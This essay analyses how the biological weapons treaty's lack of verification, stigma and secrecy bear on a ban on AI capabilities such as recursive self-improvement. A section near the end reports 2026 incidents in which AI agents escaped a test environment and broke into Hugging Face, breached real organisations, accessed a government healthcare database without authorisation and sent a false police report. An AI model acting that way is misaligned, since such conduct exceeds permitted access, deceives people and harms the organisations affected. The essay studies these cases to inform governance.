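The members' yearly exchange of data is supposed to make such guesses easier. More than 110 members took part in 2024, which the State Department presents as a steady improvement, but roughly two in five sent nothing. The bigger problem is what the forms contain. Russia has regularly answered that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. China has reported every year since 1989 without mentioning the two sites where the United States believes it once made weapons. North Korea submitted an empty form in 1990 and has sent nothing since. Nobody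 checks the forms, so a state can submit one while running a secret programme.

American findings deserve some suspicion too. The department keeps its fuller evidence in classified versions, and it is assessing its own adversaries. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government insisted that Iraq had rebuilt its biological weapons, but investigators who searched the country afterwards found none. American intelligence agencies had also made the opposite mistake with Biopreparat, whose scale they did not grasp until a defector described it. Governments that must judge purposes from a distance can be expected to make both kinds of error.

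Russia has made its own accusations, claiming in 2022 that the United States was funding biological weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine. It became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. The yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs described that year's use of the treaty's formal procedures as rare. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of investigation, and only China voted with it. The UN had said in March 2022 that it had no information about any breach by the two countries, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Russia was still pressing the allegation in September 2026. It cites American funding of Ukrainian laboratories that study pathogens, but such work is legal if its purpose is peaceful, and Russia has offered no good evidence of any other purpose.

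The episode also exposed a weakness in relying on disgrace. When nobody is responsible for establishing the facts, a government that is not paying close attention will struggle to tell a false accusation from a true one. Russia could answer the charge that it was violating the treaty by making the same charge against its accuser.

### The protocol that failed and the talks that continue

Members have tried several times to add a way to check compliance with the treaty. At the first review conference, in 1980, Sweden proposed a committee that could send fact-finding missions to suspected sites. The Soviet Union objected that a review conference was the wrong place to amend the treaty. It also had a secret biological weapons program that such missions could have exposed. The proposal failed amid the dispute over the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

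A much longer effort began in 1994, when members agreed to negotiate a binding protocol. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories, opened some of them to visits, and created an organisation that could investigate suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it. According to Lentzos, the Americans argued that the measures were too weak to detect a secret programme but intrusive enough to expose classified defence work and drug companies' commercial secrets.

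These two objections can both be true, because visits to declared laboratories fall mostly on countries that have many laboratories and declare them, while a cheating country leaves its secret site off the list. Christopher Shays, a Republican congressman who chaired hearings on the subject in 2000, asked whether any protocol would "prove more than a temporary nuisance to a determined violator", as quoted by Ehinger in *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling*. The best answer to Shays is the 1991 visits to Biopreparat, where a few days on site persuaded experienced visitors that their hosts were lying. Redlich, in *Down with the Sickness*, a survey of biological weapons, also argues that even a cursory inspection would distinguish an ordinary drug factory from a plant built for dangerous germs. That is probably right, but this distinction would not help an inspector tell a defensive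 laboratory from an offensive one.

The American government also had secret biodefence projects to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that one of them had built a small germ production plant to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered this lawful defensive research, but Washington would very likely have listed it as a compliance concern if another country had done it in secret. Several other governments also had doubts about the draft and, in Lentzos's account, were happy to let the Americans take the blame.

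Verification then stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 members set up a working group and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year. It missed that date and is now nearing its deadline. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the meetings for many years, reports in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by February 2026 there was a clear consensus on creating a further working group on compliance and verification. Members disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to confine it to the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some wanted to include the article that promises members access to peaceful biotechnology. Members also disagreed about whether the new group could consider "legally-binding" measures.

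By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft text, including almost all of the passages on what the verification talks would cover, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Provisional agreement binds nobody until the whole document passes, and because the group works by consensus, a single state can block it. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the United States was also holding out on several points. The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

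Even complete success in December would produce only a recommendation to the 2027 review conference that members begin discussing verification. Inspectors, if they ever come, are many years away. This history gives reason to doubt that states could ban a dangerous AI capability now and add verification soon afterwards. In 1972 the superpowers had reasons to accept whatever they could agree on quickly, and half a century later their successors are still negotiating over what the talks should cover. Each government has since built up laboratories, industries and secrets that inspections would disturb, and in AI those interests are growing much faster.

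### What the abstainers prove

Guthrie argues that the treaty has been an underlying success because biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives it a major part of the credit. The limited spread is hard to dispute, but crediting the treaty requires knowing what states would have done without it, and there are at least two other explanations for their restraint.

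One explanation for abstention is that biological weapons are not much use. Redlich points out that disease takes days to disable anyone, which removes most of its value on a battlefield, and that a state developing such a weapon risks delay and failure when it could buy conventional arms that work. The other explanation is that most governments never considered developing them. A country with no serious enemies and a small army would not have had a biological weapons programme in any case. For most of the 189 members, then, abstention is poor evidence for a norm, and it is misleading to count them all as successes.

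The American and British response to the Soviet revelations is a better test. By 1992 both governments knew that a nuclear-armed rival had spent twenty years breaking the treaty on an enormous scale. If fear of a rival's programme were enough to set off a new one, it should have done so then. Neither government is known to have resumed offensive work, and the United States spent its money on defence instead. The norm may explain this restraint, but so may the fact that both governments had nuclear weapons for retaliation and had already decided that biological weapons added nothing.

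The low-value explanation has its own weakness, because military usefulness is partly a matter of opinion and governments disagreed about it. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet its leaders still employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological ones. Governments that thought biological weapons useless kept the treaty, and at least some of the others broke it. The record contains no clear case of a government that badly wanted biological weapons but dropped the idea because of the treaty. Such cases may exist, but nobody can count them, because proposals rejected inside a ministry seldom leave a public trace.

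The count also omits undiscovered programmes. Of the three governments whose programmes are beyond dispute, the Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and South Africa's apartheid government gave up power. American officials allege that China had a programme during the same period, but the Chinese state did not fall and the allegation remains unproven. The proven violators are therefore largely governments that lost control of their secrets. A stable, competent state that cheated on a modest scale might not be among them.

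The record shows only that an unverified ban coexisted for fifty years with widespread abstention from a weapon that most governments did not much want. Some prohibited AI capabilities might be similarly unwanted. For example, a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons has little to offer a government that employs professional scientists. Recursive self-improvement is different, because the states and companies best placed to achieve it have the strongest reasons to want it. The relevant precedents there are the governments that wanted germ weapons, and the treaty alone is not known to have stopped any of them.

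## How stigma makes cheating costly

The governments that broke the treaty banning germ weapons did so in secret, and the secrecy made their weapons worse. Stigma may therefore weaken a programme that it fails to prevent. A government that cannot admit to a weapon has to hide it, which means spending more money, losing talent and giving up most of the influence that an open arsenal brings. If these losses are large enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a government that expects to get away with it.

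*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) gives three reasons why states hide biological weapons programmes. People find biological warfare revolting, the 1972 treaty made discovery more politically damaging, and germs work best against an enemy who is unprepared for them. The revulsion mattered even before the treaty. A 1966 British Foreign Office paper said that a responsible government could hardly be blamed for acquiring such weapons "but keeping them dark", since this avoided provoking critics in peacetime. But an army planning a surprise attack would want secrecy even if nobody disapproved of germ weapons, so not every burden of secrecy can be attributed to stigma.

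### What hiding does to the work

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan to argue that a lack of knowledge holds weapons programmes back more than a shortage of germs or equipment. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. People pass it on by working side by side, often for many months. Programme leaders who fear detection keep their staff apart and tell each of them as little as possible, which also stops the skill from spreading.

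According to the book extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the Soviet authorities deliberately avoided direct links between the programme's institutes so that nobody would know too much, and this caused repeated trouble when work moved from the laboratory to production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent another institute a sample with 400 pages of documents. The second institute tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. It then asked the developers for help. This took another three years, and the resulting weapon was different from the original.

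Living organisms are hard to work with in any laboratory, so secrecy adds to that delay but cannot explain all of it. In the same interview she describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in New York learning one step of an experiment. He succeeded there but could not repeat it at home, although nobody was hiding anything from him.

Stigma also affects who a secret programme hires. Its manager needs people who will not defect, and they are not always the people who know the subject. Iraq replaced competent scientists with politically reliable ones, and in South Africa a dentist loyal to the head of the programme ran one of its facilities. A secret programme must also spend money on cover, although the medicines that Biopreparat made as part of its cover had some value of their own.

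Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares what biological weapons programmes spent with what they produced. By her figures, the Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years. It made working weapons from familiar germs, but its work on engineered ones, the main aim of its last two decades, never got beyond an exploratory phase. Iraq spent more than $80 million in the last five years of its programme on bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent inside them. South Africa spent over $30 million in twelve years and produced only poisons for assassination.

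This is a poor return, but the American programme did not do much better. It cost about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal with no missiles to deliver it. The United States was not breaking any treaty on possession at the time, and it could recruit from its best universities. It kept the programme's details secret but did not have to hide its existence. This suggests that the difficulty of the biology was a large part of the problem everywhere, and nobody has found a way to measure how much worse concealment made it.

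The podcast's interviewer raised a selection problem. If a taboo deters most governments, the ones that go ahead will tend to be dictatorships and other badly run organisations, whose programmes might have failed even in the open. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes punished failure harshly, so staff faked results. A well-managed violator might do considerably better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that even good managers would have to choose people for loyalty and keep them apart. That seems right, but there is no known well-run covert programme to compare with the bad ones.

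### A deterrent nobody has heard of

An army also has to learn how to use a weapon. According to an article in War on the Rocks, biological programmes typically become observable when they reach large-scale weaponisation, testing and military training, while the early stages are much harder to find. A government that wants to hide its programme therefore has reason to limit this later work, which would make the weapon dependable in war. Its commanders may end up with a weapon they have never practised with and do not trust. According to Legro, a similar lack of preparation helped to keep gas out of use in the Second World War.

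The evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence about know-how, because Koblentz reports that the Soviet Union and Iraq both developed doctrines for using biological weapons against targets behind enemy lines. He thinks the belief that these weapons are useless relies too heavily on the US decision to give them up in 1969. A country with a grievance and without America's other weapons might judge differently.

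His evidence about deterrence is stronger. A weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States, the countries this plan should have deterred, learned of it only in 1995, when Iraqi officials revealed it. North Korea reportedly made a similar mistake in the late 1960s. It behaved aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea then moderated its behaviour.

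A government could try to escape this by hinting that it has biological weapons, but hints can make those weapons less effective. An enemy who learns which germ to expect can vaccinate its troops and stock up on medicines, and Koblentz thinks the mere availability of such defences makes biological weapons a poor deterrent. A nuclear state can announce its arsenal without this drawback because no defence works against a nuclear explosion. Even without stigma, a government with biological weapons would have to choose between surprising its enemy and frightening it. Stigma makes the choice harder by adding a penalty for revealing the weapons.

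### When cheating pays

A simple model puts these costs together. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Cheating pays when

hV − K − pS > 0

where:

- V is the value the capability would have if its owner could hold it openly;
- h is the share of that value that survives secrecy;
- K is the cost of hiding;
- p is the chance of exposure;
- S is the penalty if exposure comes.

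Keeping the ban has a payoff of zero. Suppose that V is 100, K is 10, p is 0.3 and S is 50, so that the expected penalty, pS, is 15. Whether cheating is better than keeping the ban then depends on how much of the capability's value remains when it is kept secret.

| Share surviving secrecy (h) | Value kept (hV) | Cost of hiding (K) | Expected penalty (pS) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
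| 0.6 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 35 |

In the first case, which resembles a weapon whose main use is to frighten people, the government does better by keeping the ban. In the second, it gains a lot by cheating. Cheating breaks even at h = 0.25, where the value kept equals the other two costs. At h = 0.6, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 167 to remove the gain from cheating.

In the first case, secrecy reduces the payoff from cheating much more than punishment does: it destroys 80 units of value, while the expected penalty is only 15. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ban could hold with a modest penalty and a modest chance of exposure if the forbidden thing is nearly worthless when kept secret. With the same penalty and chance of exposure, the ban could fail if the forbidden thing works well in secret.

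The model leaves out how its terms affect one another. A government that hides its programme more thoroughly lowers p but raises K, and probably lowers h as well by dividing its teams. The model also treats exposure as a penalty that leaves the capability intact, although exposure can ruin a germ weapon by letting the enemy prepare. Finally, it sets the value of keeping the ban at zero, but a government that believes its rivals are cheating will compare cheating with falling behind, as Alibek's colleagues in Biopreparat probably did.

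The values also differ between governments. Defenders of the biological weapons treaty have argued that even a low chance of detection will deter states, since the weapons are of so little use to them. In the model, their claim is that hV is small. Koblentz replies that this holds for states satisfied with their position, which also have allies and a reputation to lose. A state that already intends to overturn the existing order by force may value the weapon highly and care little about disgrace, which would make V higher and S lower. If he is right, stigma works best on the governments that were least likely to cheat.

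The penalty is uncertain even for a state with a lot to lose. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Amanda Moodie Muldowney points out that most countries have never said how they would respond to a violation, so a would-be violator has to guess. She also discusses a 1961 argument by Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, that world opinion does little harm to a violator because people soon forget. S is large only if disgrace leads to sanctions, hostile alliances or other concrete consequences.

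### What a hidden AI model is still good for

A company that trained a model with a prohibited capability could not sell it or open it to the public. The company would also have trouble staffing the project, because it could recruit only people it trusted to keep quiet, and they could not publish their work or ask colleagues outside the project for help. If the company wanted the model only to sell it, h would be close to zero and the company would have little reason to break the ban, even without verification.

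But the company could also use the model internally. A model that is good at research can write software, analyse experiments and help design the next model, and the company can sell the results without saying how it got them. Iraq's hidden warheads had no such everyday use. A government could use a secret model to find ways into foreign computer networks. It would want to hide that ability even without a ban, because announcing it would prompt its targets to improve their defences, so a ban that forced it to keep the model secret would take away little of the model's value.

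The know-how problem is also smaller, at least once the model exists. Even with 400 pages of documents, the Soviet institute could not reproduce a weapon that another institute had already made. A trained model is a file, and a copy works like the original on suitable machines, so a secret project can give it to a second team without sending the people who built it. Training the model still takes a skilled group, and dividing that group would slow it down, much as it slowed the weapons scientists. However, a model that does research could make up for some of the colleagues whom secrecy excludes. Nobody knows how much it could make up for, but if it were a lot, h would rise as the systems improved, and secrecy would slow work least on the most capable ones.

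So h probably varies a lot between the prohibited capabilities. It hardly matters for a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, because such a model would be worth little to its owner even if used openly. Uncontrolled self-replication has no obvious commercial use either, though a military hacking unit might find a use for it. Recursive self-improvement is the difficult case, because it already takes place inside the developer and most of its benefit comes from better models. For that capability, 0.6 looks like a more reasonable guess than 0.2, and it may be too low.

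A company that depends on its customers would lose more if caught hiding a model than an intelligence agency would, so the same ban could restrain the company and have little effect on the agency. Exposure also does less damage to an AI capability than to a biological weapon. An enemy who learns about an anthrax weapon can vaccinate against it, but a research model is just as useful after a newspaper reveals it, unless somebody makes the owner switch it off.

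The cost of hiding, K, depends partly on whether a developer can conceal the computers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that countries can probably see much of one another's AI projects now, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They make this judgement while discussing whether states could sabotage rival projects, and give little detail about how the monitoring would work. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI.

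Even if they are right, a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one training a permitted model. A company that already owns large sites for lawful work could run the forbidden project in one of them, without a secret building. Its ordinary business would provide the cover and pay for itself, so K might be very small. A country with no large AI industry would be in a much worse position, because it would struggle to explain a sudden purchase of thousands of chips.

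### How secrecy protects a programme from its critics

The argument so far assumes that whoever decides to cheat knows the drawbacks of cheating. Secrecy makes that less likely, because the people who might have called a programme useless or dangerous do not know it exists. Koblentz argues, with cases from three countries, that secret germ programmes escaped their own governments' control.

The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon ordered the government to destroy them all. No outside body checked the agency's holdings, and the stock came to light in a 1975 congressional investigation. An internal review found that the programme had been compartmentalised to a degree "extreme even by CIA standards". In South Africa, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the committee overseeing Project Coast had approved large sums for work it made no effort to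 understand. The programme's managers also misled two presidents, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, about its offensive purpose.

The Soviet case is the most serious because a head of government tried to stop the work and failed. In May 1990, under pressure from Britain and the United States, Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree halting Biopreparat's research, development and testing of weapons. General Yury Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, got a clause into the decree that allowed funding for all its activities to continue. He then kept the decree from the directors of his institutes. The decree's main effect was to make Biopreparat hide its work better from the civilians in the Kremlin.

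The model treats the cheater as a single person who adds up the gains and losses, but Kalinin kept his budget and his position whether or not the Soviet Union gained anything from the weapons. A programme can harm a country and still benefit the people who run it. If those people also control what the leadership hears, the country may keep funding the programme for years. On this view, the failures that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes are less reassuring than they look, because the secrecy that made the weapons worse also kept the bad news from the people who could have cancelled them.

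Stigma can stop a government from discussing a weapon even when the programme is legal. When Nixon announced his review in 1969, he recalled that in his eight years on Eisenhower's National Security Council, chemical and biological weapons had been "really considered taboo". Disgust at the weapons may have delayed the review that ended the American biological weapons programme, though the country's secrecy about all its weapons must have played a part.

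A hidden AI project would have the same defect, with worse consequences. Its owner could not invite outside researchers to test the model, and staff who noticed something wrong would have few people to tell. A germ bomb that does not work wastes money, but an AI system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend could do damage while they were still using it in secret, and they would have a strong reason not to ask for help. A stigma could therefore reduce the number of dangerous projects but make each remaining one more dangerous. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many developers the stigma deters. If h is as high as it seems to be for recursive self-improvement, the stigma may deter few of the developers capable of it.

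## How cheating comes to light without inspectors

Stigma can punish only violations that people discover. Without inspectors, outsiders have learned of secret germ-weapons programmes through accidents, defectors and changes of government, and proof has usually taken more than a decade. Several unauthorised actions by AI systems in 2026 came to light within weeks or months, but none breached a ban.

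### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. The first published report appeared six months later in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

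Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. An American professor who was living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States, and the following year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

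Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, had to rebuild the cases from other sources. They worked from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, gravestones, and interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list. They dropped three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also documented 11 survivors.

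The team then mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew, 60 fell in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site on 2 April.

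This settled where the anthrax came from, but not what it was for. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from lawful defensive research. American weapons veterans thought the release must have been far larger. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, said that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told the American television series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Outsiders needed someone who had been part of the programme to tell them the purpose of the work.

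### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, a microbiologist who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, was the first person to defect from it. He reached Britain in late 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took force. Lentzos notes that the Soviet Union had created a special clearance for the programme, above top secret. British and American officials raised Pasechnik's account with Moscow in private, so the public still had no proof. Alibek left Russia in 1992, the year of Yeltsin's admission, and his account showed that even the harshest American accusations had understated the programme.

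Iraq's best-known defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons industry and fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq had first admitted to a biological weapons programme the month before, after UN inspectors traced imports that it could not explain. Kamel's defection brought out the rest, and he often gets the credit for exposing the programme. He returned to Iraq six months later and was killed within days.

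All three men spoke from abroad, where their governments could not easily reach them. South Africa's programme became public through testimony at home, after the government that ran it had lost power.

| Case | Start of the count | Public proof | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | 1975, treaty in force | 1992, Yeltsin's admission | 17 |
| Sverdlovsk release | 1979 | 1992 admission, 1994 study | 13 to 15 |
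| South African programme | 1981 | 1998, public testimony | 17 |
| Iraqi programme | 1991, ratification | 1995, Iraq's admissions | 4 |

Iraq's delay is the shortest, and it is the only case in which inspectors were at work. The delay would be about ten years if counted from the programme's revival in the mid-1980s. Any programmes still undiscovered would make the average longer.

The delay also weakens the penalty. The Soviet and apartheid governments no longer existed when the proof came out, so most of the embarrassment fell on successors who had not started the programmes. A leader who expects exposure in 15 years has little personal reason to fear it.

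### Why suspicion changed little

The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk one of its main charges against the Soviet Union. It was right about the source of the outbreak, but some of its evidence was wrong. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the circumstantial evidence compelling, partly because the army had supposedly handled the outbreak almost alone and the authorities had concealed what the disease was. Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had taken little part in the medical response, and that local newspapers and posters had warned people about anthrax, though they blamed meat. American analysts also concluded that the later deaths came from eating infected meat because they thought inhaled anthrax killed quickly, but some victims had fallen ill as late as six weeks after breathing it in.

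A government without its own spies or satellites therefore had to weigh a plausible Soviet denial against an American accusation with weak points. It could also accept that an accident had happened and still believe the laboratory was doing legal defensive work.

The accusations did not stop the programme, and a decade of Western suspicion did not make Soviet leaders give up the weapons. The accident did persuade them to move production, to a plant at Stepnogorsk. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region, later recalled that Moscow ordered the production facilities there scrapped after the outbreak, and that he found out years afterwards that the work had moved.

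In the same years, the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably added to his doubts about the Sverdlovsk accusation, which was true, because both claims came from the same agencies.

False accusations can make later ones much less convincing, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is cheating, and the accuser catches nine cheats out of ten. If the accuser also wrongly accuses one honest state in ten, an accusation raises the outsider's estimate to about 69 percent. If the outsider comes to believe that the accuser wrongly accuses four honest states in ten, the same accusation raises it only to 36 percent. This loss of trust helps real cheats. It also gives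 honest states less reason to keep the ban, because they may be disgraced whether or not they cheat. The American claims about Iraq in 2003 and the Russian claims about Ukraine probably did both kinds of damage.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a detailed account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation.

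Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The longest delay before disclosure was therefore between three and four months.

More cases followed in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against five AI companies, lists several. In one, which the BBC and the *New York Times* reported on 23 September, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. In another, which ABC News reported on 12 October, citing officials, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has tested the complaint's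 allegations. The other defendants are Google, Meta and SpaceX, but the examples in the introduction all involve OpenAI or Anthropic models.

These incidents were accidents in testing or ordinary use. No rule prohibited creating the capabilities involved, so the incidents are poor evidence of how quickly a breach of a capability ban would be discovered.

They came to light quickly because the agents affected outsiders, and the developers had records of what the agents did and were willing to talk. Under a ban, developers might no longer be willing. A company that reports an accident today admits to poor security, but if the accident revealed a prohibited capability, the company would also be admitting that it broke the ban. Its records would help investigators only if it handed them over. The KGB had good records of the Sverdlovsk victims but kept them secret for years.

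How much an accident reveals depends on the capability. A system that copied itself onto other people's computers without permission would leave evidence with its victims, and the escape might prove that the developer had broken the taboo. Recursive self-improvement could go on for years inside one company without affecting anyone outside it, so exposing it would depend almost entirely on staff.

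Compulsory reporting would reduce the reliance on goodwill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, the bill's Democratic author was reworking it to expand that reporting and require disclosures about recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But companies would still write the reports, and a company hiding a forbidden project would be the least likely to report honestly.

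### What protects an AI employee who speaks up

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show how little the law helped him. American private-sector employees generally have protection when they report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. A ban on certain capabilities would therefore help whistleblowers even if nobody enforced it, because they would have a violation to report.

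California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives whistleblowers some protection. It covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a secret project in other work might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Sayidali and colleagues add that the law protects safety warnings only if they concern a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who saw the early stages of a forbidden project would have to argue that it could lead to harm on that scale.

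The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This covers a wider range of workers than California's law does, but they have to connect their concern to one of the Act's rules, and it may do little for a researcher at an American laboratory.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The leading proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and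 Senator Chris Coons had also proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. The defence bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and need reintroducing.

Protection against being fired is weaker when the employer can give another reason for the dismissal. A senior safety executive at OpenAI lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A former xAI engineer sued in California in June, claiming the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

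### Would a secret AI project leak sooner than a weapons institute?

Leaks seem much more likely from AI companies than they were from Biopreparat. AI researchers can quit, travel, talk to journalists and join a competitor, and many already criticise their employers in public. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining about confidentiality agreements. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies also worry that a scandal will drive away the people they need. Soviet institute directors did not have to worry about losing their scientists to Western companies.

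Competition between companies exposes less cheating than one might expect. An engineer who moves to a rival can bring knowledge of a forbidden project, but the rival may prefer copying the project to exposing it. If several companies were breaking the ban, each would have a reason to keep quiet about the others. Staff turnover spreads secrets within the industry faster than it brings them to the public, and the people with the most knowledge often have the most money at stake.

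National security classification would remove many of the remaining advantages. Staff would need clearances, could not freely discuss their work with a new employer, and would risk prison for talking to a journalist. The federal whistleblower law for government employees uses the same "substantial and specific" standard as Grassley's bill but excludes the intelligence agencies, whose staff must raise concerns through approved channels. An executive order of June 2026 already directs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the most advanced AI models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The order does not classify the companies' own work, and developers submit their models voluntarily. But if a government test found a forbidden ability, the public might never hear about it.

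Secret programmes in democracies do leak. The CIA's toxin stock became public about five years after Nixon ordered its destruction. That was quick compared with the Soviet case, but AI developers now replace their strongest models several times a year. A classified project hidden for that long could use a forbidden capability to build many generations of better models before outsiders could object.

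## When scientists and engineers refuse

Scientists and engineers can prevent a forbidden project by refusing to work on it, whereas a whistleblower exposes one that already exists. Every germ-weapons programme needed microbiologists, and every frontier AI model needs people who know how to train one. If enough of these specialists thought the work disgraceful, a government that wanted a forbidden capability and expected to escape detection could still fail to get it.

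A single refusal does much less than a single leak, though, because somebody else usually fills the vacancy, while a leak can expose a whole programme.

### When refusal can stop a project

If N people have a skill and a project needs n of them, refusal blocks the project only when more than N − n people refuse. Suppose a project needs fifty people. If a thousand qualify, 951 have to refuse, and even if nine in ten did, the remaining hundred would be twice as many as the project needs. If only sixty qualify, eleven refusals are enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why the scarcity of a skill can matter more than how strongly people object.

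Refusers also need to know about one another, because someone who refuses alone loses a job and achieves nothing if the next candidate accepts. A public pledge or a professional body can assure people that others will refuse too. Refusers must also be able to refuse without prison, ruin or blacklisting, and the employer must have no good substitute for them, such as less scrupulous staff, foreign recruits or machines.

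All these conditions held when California planned to execute Michael Morales in February 2006. A federal judge, worried that the drugs might leave him in pain, required the state to have qualified medical staff present. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend, then withdrew shortly before the execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. The American Medical Association had long told doctors not to take part in executions, and the two anaesthetists lost little by refusing. The state found no licensed replacement and called off the execution. California has executed nobody since, partly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium. Many other states went on executing prisoners, because their courts let them use staff who were willing to take part.

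### Who joined the banned programmes

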